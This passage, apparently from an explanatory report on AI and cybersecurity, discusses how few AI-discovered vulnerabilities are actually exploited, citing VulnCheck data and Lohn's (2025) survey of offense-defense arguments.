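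Attackers often do not use the flaws they know about. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on only 14 of the 1,061 flaws it attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. The formula counts a flaw as lost once an attacker finds it, so it overestimates the number of attacks, though it may still rank the scenarios correctly.

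Finding flaws is also only part of the contest between attackers and defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that no single answer covers them all. For example, defenders can recover from an attack, but they need their systems to work reliably, while an attacker can tolerate many failures. Schneier expects that if easy flaws become scarce, attackers will turn to deceiving users and stealing passwords, which no fix to the photo viewer would prevent.
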